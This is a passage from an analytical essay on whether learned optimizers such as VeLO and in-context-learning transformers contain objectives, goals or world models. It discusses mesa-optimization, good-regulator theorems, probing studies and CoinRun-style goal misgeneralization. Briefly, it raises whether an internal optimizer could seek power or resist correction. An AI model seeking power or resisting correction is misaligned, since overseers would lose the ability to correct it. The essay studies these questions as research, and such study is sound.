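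The effect can be large. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 6, 5, each y is twice the x before it, and the final 5 is the x whose y is to be predicted, so the right answer is 10. A least-squares fit to all the neighboring pairs, including 2 → 3 and 6 → 5, gives a multiplier of 1.12 and an answer of 5.6.

This result resembles the behavior of the CoinRun agent, which kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin. The network still lowers a well-defined loss, but one that suits its training sequences rather than the new prompt. One can also describe this without an objective, since the first layer just keeps pairing neighbors as it did in training. Putting a specially tuned separator token between examples improved the results considerably, without any change to the network's other weights.

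The last candidate is whatever the prompt requests. This is the most natural description of a large language model, because the same weights translate, summarize or sort reviews depending on the text they receive. But in most prompts, doing what is requested is also the most likely continuation of the text. To separate the two, a prompt could ask for correct translations but include the same mistake in every example. Correcting the mistake would then fit the request, though repeating it would fit the examples and probably be the most likely continuation. The result would show which description better predicts the output, but not that the model contains an optimizer that has that objective.

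### Is squared error a real objective?

When the 2022 results appeared, readers debated online whether they were relevant to the optimizers that worry AI safety researchers. Some pointed out that the trained layers run a known optimization algorithm on a known loss, and so seem to be clear examples of what Hubinger and colleagues call mesa-optimization. Others replied that the definition of mesa-optimization requires an explicitly represented objective, and that these layers lack one.

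The second argument distinguishes a program that can compute the slope of any function it is given from one that computes a fixed formula, which happens to be the slope of one particular function. A linear attention layer is the second kind. In the worked example, if the second y were 40 instead of 4, one step on the squared error would move w to 8.2 instead of 1. A step on the absolute error wouldn't change, because it depends only on whether each prediction is too high or too low. No instruction can switch the layer from one loss to the other. The critics argued that if an optimizer doesn't have to be able to switch, every program counts as an optimizer.

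That last step goes too far. The layer's steps lower the error on new examples and from different starting points, and more layers lower it further, so the objective isn't just a function made up afterwards to match the layer's output. Still, the demand for an optimizer that can change its target raises a good question. One defender asked the critics whether it would be enough for a circuit to switch between three losses when the prompt changed, or when someone edited one number inside it, and nobody offered a clear dividing line.

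This test favors VeLO over the attention layer, because VeLO will work on any loss whose gradients it receives. But an objective that anyone can replace is not obviously the optimizer's own. The attention layer is more like GDₒ, the version of gradient descent with a built-in objective, because it always lowers squared error on whatever examples the prompt contains. The layer is therefore a better candidate than VeLO for having a goal if that requires a fixed objective, but not if it requires the ability to take on new ones.

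Another objection was that squared error measures how well an internal model fits some data, not how the transformer's answers affect the world. Lowering it therefore gives the transformer no reason to seek power or resist correction. A defender answered that restricting the definition of an optimizer to such dangerous systems would also exclude the gradient descent that trains neural networks, which everyone calls an optimizer. Both points are right. The experiments show that training can produce an internal optimizer, which some people had thought too inefficient to arise, but not that it tends to produce one whose objective concerns outcomes beyond its own predictions.

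### With no gradient from outside

| | VeLO | Small transformer trained to learn in context | MesaNet layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the optimizer | Meta-training | Training | People |
| Source of the loss | The user | Training, within the limits of the architecture | People chose squared error, and training determines what it fits |
| Source of the gradient | A separate program | The layers themselves | The layer itself |
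| What changes during a run | Another network's weights | Activity inside the same network | The layer's internal state |
| Number of steps | Set by the user | Set by the number of layers | Up to a limit, or until the error is small enough |

Von Oswald and colleagues note that training discovers the objectives of MesaNet's layers but not their optimizers. In VeLO, training discovers the optimizer but not the objective. In the small transformers of 2022 and 2023, training shaped both the objective and the optimizer.

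The learned curvature correction also bears on Butlin's requirement that a system learn to do things for the sake of later benefits. Transforming the inputs does not by itself improve the fit, but it makes the next gradient step more effective. Training calculates how each layer affects the final prediction through all the later layers, so it can favor an early change for its later benefits. However, the transformation and the gradient step both happen within a single prediction. We can call this instrumental behavior if we treat the layers as an optimizer acting on the tokens, but not if we treat the whole transformer as the system, because then there is only an input and an output.

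Because no error signal comes from outside, the transformer has to compute one. In the worked example, after the first layer the tokens hold the remaining errors, 1 and 2, and the second layer uses them to improve the prediction. These errors don't yet represent the objective, since the layer never squares them or adds them up, but experimenters can change them. If someone sets both to zero after the first layer, the second layer will leave the prediction at 3, even though the right answer is still 6. Nobody has found a comparable quantity in VeLO that measures how far it is from a low final loss.

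## Does a world model give a learned optimizer a goal?

A system can pursue an outcome by predicting what each possible output would lead to and choosing the one with the best predicted result. To do this, it needs a world model, an internal state that represents what an environment is like or how it will respond and that the system uses to choose outputs. A learned optimizer's environment is the network it is training and the training data, so its world model would predict how the loss responds to an update. Many researchers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term has covered models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators. In this looser sense, a predictive model counts as a world model even if the system doesn't use it to choose outputs.

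Two theorems seem to imply that anything good at reaching outcomes must contain a world model. If they applied to VeLO, it would contain one, even though nobody has found one there.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, work with three variables. S is the state of some system, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. For a thermostat, these could be the outside temperature, the heating and the room temperature. A regulator succeeds to the extent that it makes the outcome predictable, which means making its entropy as low as possible:

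H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes with r₂, which leads to z₂. Always giving the response that leads to the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so an optimal regulator never responds to one state in ways that lead to different outcomes. It may still choose at random between responses with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. They conclude that the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each state. R is then a function of S, which is all they mean by calling the regulator a model.

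The toy tasks show how little that is. Let S be the curvature (1 or 3), R the change in x, and Z the weight after one step from x = 1. The rule "subtract 1 from x" always ends at 0, so Z has zero entropy. R is the same for both curvatures, but a constant is still a function of S, so the rule counts as a model of the curvature even though it never uses it. "Add 5 to x" does equally well by this measure, because it always ends at 6. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* makes both objections, illustrating the second with a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. The rule that meta-training selects, with θ = 0.357, ends at 0.643 on the flat task and −0.071 on the steep one. Z then has one bit of entropy, so the rule is not optimal in this sense and the theorem does not cover it.

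The proof also assumes that the regulator observes S perfectly. Some writers nevertheless take the title literally. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues against using the theorem to show that machines are conscious, but grants that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can attribute beliefs about the environment to every good regulator, and that these beliefs always change consistently as the regulator acts and receives new inputs. The result holds at least for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. The observer first picks the outcomes that count as good, then finds a set of joint states of regulator and environment that lies within those outcomes and that the pair never leaves. When the regulator is in a given state, the observer attributes to it the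 belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that regulator state in the set.

But the beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. The toy rule keeps x between −1 and 1 on its training tasks, and since it has no memory, an observer can attribute to it only the permanent belief that x is in that range. Momentum keeps a running sum of gradients, so its attributed belief can change. When the sum is large and positive, x is about to fall a long way, so the belief would exclude values of x already near −1. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They also stress that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system, so their theorem cannot show that VeLO contains anything that a doorstop lacks.

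### When a regulator has to remember

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model of the system it regulates. The regulator receives information in two rounds, keeps as little as possible from the first, and must act optimally after the second. The second round can present many different problems, enough that any difference in what the first round revealed about the system would matter for at least one of them. Under these conditions, the regulator must store, in some encoding, exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states given the first-round information.

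Suppose a rule learns the curvature a, which is either 1 or 3, in the first round and must output a weight x ≥ 0 in the second. If the requested loss is always zero, the answer is x = 0 for either curvature, and the rule doesn't need to store a. If the requested loss might instead be 1.5, the answer for that request is x = 1 when a = 3 and about 1.73 when a = 1, so the rule has to store a.

VeLO's inputs also arrive over time, and its LSTMs have limited memory. But it receives the length of the run at the start, and no later input specifies a task other than the one it was selected for, which is to reach a low final loss. Meta-training did not make it store as little as possible, and nobody has shown that its updates are optimal. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect VeLO to store a model.

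### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. Their environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent observes the state fully. The agent is a deterministic policy that receives the history so far and a goal. A goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences, and each subgoal must hold now, at the next step or eventually. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

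It follows that someone who can query the policy with different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 when n = 101 and 0.007 when n = 10,001. Even an agent that fails often can yield an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences.

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.3. The experimenter asks the agent to try it ten times and to use its first move to commit to getting either at most k successes or more than k. With k = 2, an ideal agent commits to "more than 2", which has a probability of 62%. With k = 3, it commits to "at most 3", which has a probability of 65%. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the success probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36, and can narrow the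 range with more trials.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

Later work relaxes the conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random and observe only part of their environment, and shows that competence at far fewer goals is enough. For agents that choose at random, the result requires δ to be below one half. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also allow partial observation, if the experimenter can repeatedly restart the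 environment.

None of this applies to a learned optimizer, because the theorem depends on the variety of goals an agent can be given. A user can give VeLO a different loss to lower, but can't ask it to make the loss cross 2 exactly three times and then settle at 1. VeLO also observes gradients and summary statistics instead of the full state of the training run, though the later theorems suggest that this is a smaller obstacle to applying the result.

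VeLO was meta-trained on many tasks, but these were many environments with one kind of goal, whereas the theorem concerns many goals in one environment. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt is closer to VeLO's situation. It shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The theorem would apply to VeLO only if VeLO were guaranteed to perform well across such changes, and its failures on large models and long runs make that unlikely.

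Conversely, Richens and colleagues prove that if all of an agent's goals concern only the next step, even a perfect policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the desired state, but not how likely. Much the same is true of a rule scored on a single update.

### Pursuit without prediction

The theorems leave open whether a system can pursue one goal without a model. A thermostat seems to, since it compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off without predicting what the heating will do. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it inferior, because the error has to occur before the regulator can respond. In their example, a cow's brain can raise heat production when its blood cools, but skin sensors usually detect cold air first, so the cow reacts before its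 blood temperature falls.

Gradient descent is error-controlled too, since it measures the slope at every step instead of predicting it. Richens and colleagues quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks's slogan for this approach, that the world is its own best model. The approach works well for optimizers because the gradient takes little computation and provides the information that would otherwise have to come from a model.

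DQN, the Atari player, is a harder case for the view that goals require models. It does not predict the next screen, yet Butlin counts it as an agent with a goal. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes the opposite position, that the essential property of agency is the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions. That would exclude thermostats, gradient descent and probably every known learned optimizer. But it would also exclude an animal that finds food by moving to where a smell is stronger, which most people would say is looking for food. A better reason to care about models is that they allow a system to pursue an outcome in new ways when the old ones stop working.

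### Update rules whose agents make predictions

The best evidence of prediction in a learned update rule comes from reinforcement learning. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule learned through meta-training, which determined both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. This produced an alternative to value functions, the estimates of future reward that people usually build into such algorithms. Although meta-training used only toy environments, the rule also worked on Atari games.

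The rule that Oh and colleagues published in 2025 is much stronger. *Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's summary of the work, reports that it scored 13.86 on Atari, averaged over the middle part of the results, and beat earlier rules written by people. The rule is a network that produces targets, and training moves the agent's outputs toward them. These outputs include the agent's policy and predictions whose meaning nobody fixed in advance. The researchers found that the predictions contained information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the agent's choices would soon be.

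The agent, not the rule that trains it, makes these predictions. The rule can use them much as DQN used its estimate for the open door to raise its estimate for the key. But the rule computes only one set of targets, from what has happened. To use a world model of training, it would instead have to predict how well the agent would play after each of several possible updates, then choose among them. The predictions are also not a world model in the sense that Richens and colleagues use, because they indicate that a large reward is near but not which action leads where.

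The discovered rule therefore differs from VeLO in that it trains an agent to anticipate events. On Butlin's view, that agent has a goal because reinforcement learning shaped it. If the rule itself has a goal, that goal would still have to come from the rule's history or from something that nobody has found in its network.

### Agents that adapt within an episode

Networks trained with RL² and similar methods adapt to a new task only through changes in their internal activity, as VeLO's LSTMs do during a run. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* describes networks trained this way on a gambling problem with four options whose payouts drift.

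*Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* points to a formal connection between this kind of meta-training and Bayesian inference, in which meta-training supplies the prior (the network's expectations about which tasks are likely).

A small gambling problem shows what such an agent might do. One machine pays out 55% of the time. The other pays out at an unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, so its first pull pays out with probability 0.5. With one pull left, the familiar machine is better. With two pulls left, the unknown one is the better choice for the first pull. If it pays out, the chance that it will do so again rises to ⅔, and the agent should stay. If not, the agent should switch. This plan gives an average of

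0.5 + ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 0.55 = 1.108

payouts, compared with 1.10 from playing the familiar machine twice. The first pull is worth making only because of what it reveals.

A search that scores whole episodes can select this behavior, but so can a rule with no probabilities produce it: try the unknown machine, stay after a win, and switch after a loss. Bayes-optimal behavior on a simple task is therefore poor evidence of an internal model, even if the agent seems to be predicting consequences. The evidence is stronger with more machines and longer episodes, because a complete table of responses soon becomes too large for the network, while a running summary of each machine's record stays small. Even then, the network could map the summary directly to a choice without predicting anything.

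The same distinction would apply to an optimizer that took an exploratory step, accepting a higher loss for now to measure the curvature. No one has reported VeLO doing this. If it did, experimenters would still need to find out whether it predicted the benefit or was only repeating a behavior that had helped in meta-training.

### Maps inside transformers

Researchers look for world models inside transformers with probes, small classifiers trained to read facts from a network's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* recounts a well-known case. In 2023, Li and others found that a transformer trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello represented the position on the board, and that this representation affected its predictions. Nanda and others then showed that a linear probe, the simplest kind, could read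 the position.

The effect on predictions matters because a probe can find information in a network without showing that the network uses it. But the Othello network was trained to predict which moves come next, not to win. Its model of the current board helps it make those predictions, and nothing in this evidence suggests that the network picks moves for their effect on the game.

The 2026 study looked for both a map and a plan in a system with an explicit task. The researchers gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square, one move at a time. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes. The share of the model's moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which counts against the model having learned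 habits tied to particular layouts.

The model was less reliable when the grid contained a key it didn't need. If a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This resembles the CoinRun team's agent, which collected more keys than it could use, although here the model still nearly always reached the goal.

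To look for a map, the researchers trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activity just before it began to reason. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70% of the time. On one grid size it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The map was imprecise but covered what matters most for the task. The probe usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at finding walls.

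They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, against about 87% on the real grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. This is consistent with a system that heads for the goal but has a faulty picture of where things are. Some of the matches must be luck, however, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal.

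Another probe read the next ten moves at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time. Guessing each move at random would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but repeating one guess would do better, because a walker in an open grid often repeats the same move. After the model reasoned, the probe got the first move right 66.5% of the time, but longer plans and the map became harder to read.

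The evidence that the model has a map is much better than the evidence that it uses the map to choose moves. When the researchers replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place, its choice of moves changed only if they did this in all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. These results are consistent with the model storing the map in many places, but also with the probes having read a copy that the model does not use.

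The paper also cites several studies in which language models select a later word before producing the words that lead up to it. This is closer to choosing an output because of what it leads to, and nobody has evidence of this kind for VeLO.

### Predicting and choosing

A simple optimizer can show what the missing evidence would look like. Suppose the gradient is 3 and the rule has an internal estimate of the curvature, a = 3. It can predict how much an update d will change the loss:

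predicted change = 3d + ½ad²

Suppose an update rule contains a model that predicts the change in loss from a step d as 3d + ad²/2, where 3 is the gradient and a is an estimate of the curvature. With a = 3, the predicted change is −1.5 for d = −1 and −1.125 for d = −0.5. A rule that compares the two and takes the step with the lower prediction outputs −1. If a is changed to 6, the predictions become 0 and −0.75, and the rule outputs −0.5. A second rule makes the same predictions and logs them, but always subtracts 0.357 times the gradient. Changing a in this rule affects the log but not the update. Both rules contain the same predictive model, but only the first uses it as a world model, because only its update depends on the predictions.

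The first rule also needs a ranking of outcomes. If someone reverses the ranking, the rule will use the same predictions to pick the update with the higher predicted loss. A model of how training responds is equally useful for lowering the loss, raising it or holding it at 2. So even a perfect predictive model would not be enough to give VeLO a goal. VeLO would also need a preference among the predicted outcomes, or something in its mechanism with the same effect.

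That mechanism can be as simple as the formula d = −g/a, which gives the best update directly, −1 for the first estimate and −0.5 for the second. It therefore responds to the edited curvature without comparing candidates. L-BFGS, one of the hand-designed methods in Li and Malik's comparison, works similarly. Its estimate of the curvature amounts to a small model of how the slope will change after a step.

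| System | What it is known to predict | Do the predictions guide its outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| VeLO | At most that gradients will continue much as before | Not by comparing what different updates would do |
| Oh and colleagues' rule (2025) | The agents it trains predict large rewards and their own randomness | They help to train the agent, but the rule does not compare possible updates |
| Recurrent agents on gambling problems | Possibly the odds of each machine | Their behavior fits, but fixed responses could produce it |
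| Othello transformer | The next move, using the position on the board | Yes, but it does not choose moves in order to win |
| GPT-OSS-20B on a grid | Probably its next few moves | Its moves fit the decoded map, but editing single layers had no effect |
| L-BFGS | How the slope responds to a step | Yes, through a formula |
| Wu and colleagues' look-ahead program | The loss five steps ahead | Yes, by simulating the steps and adjusting the settings |

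The last two optimizers in the table are the clearest cases of using predictions to choose updates, and people designed both. If using a world model is what gives an optimizer a goal, then some hand-designed optimizers already have goals, but no learned optimizer is yet known to have one.
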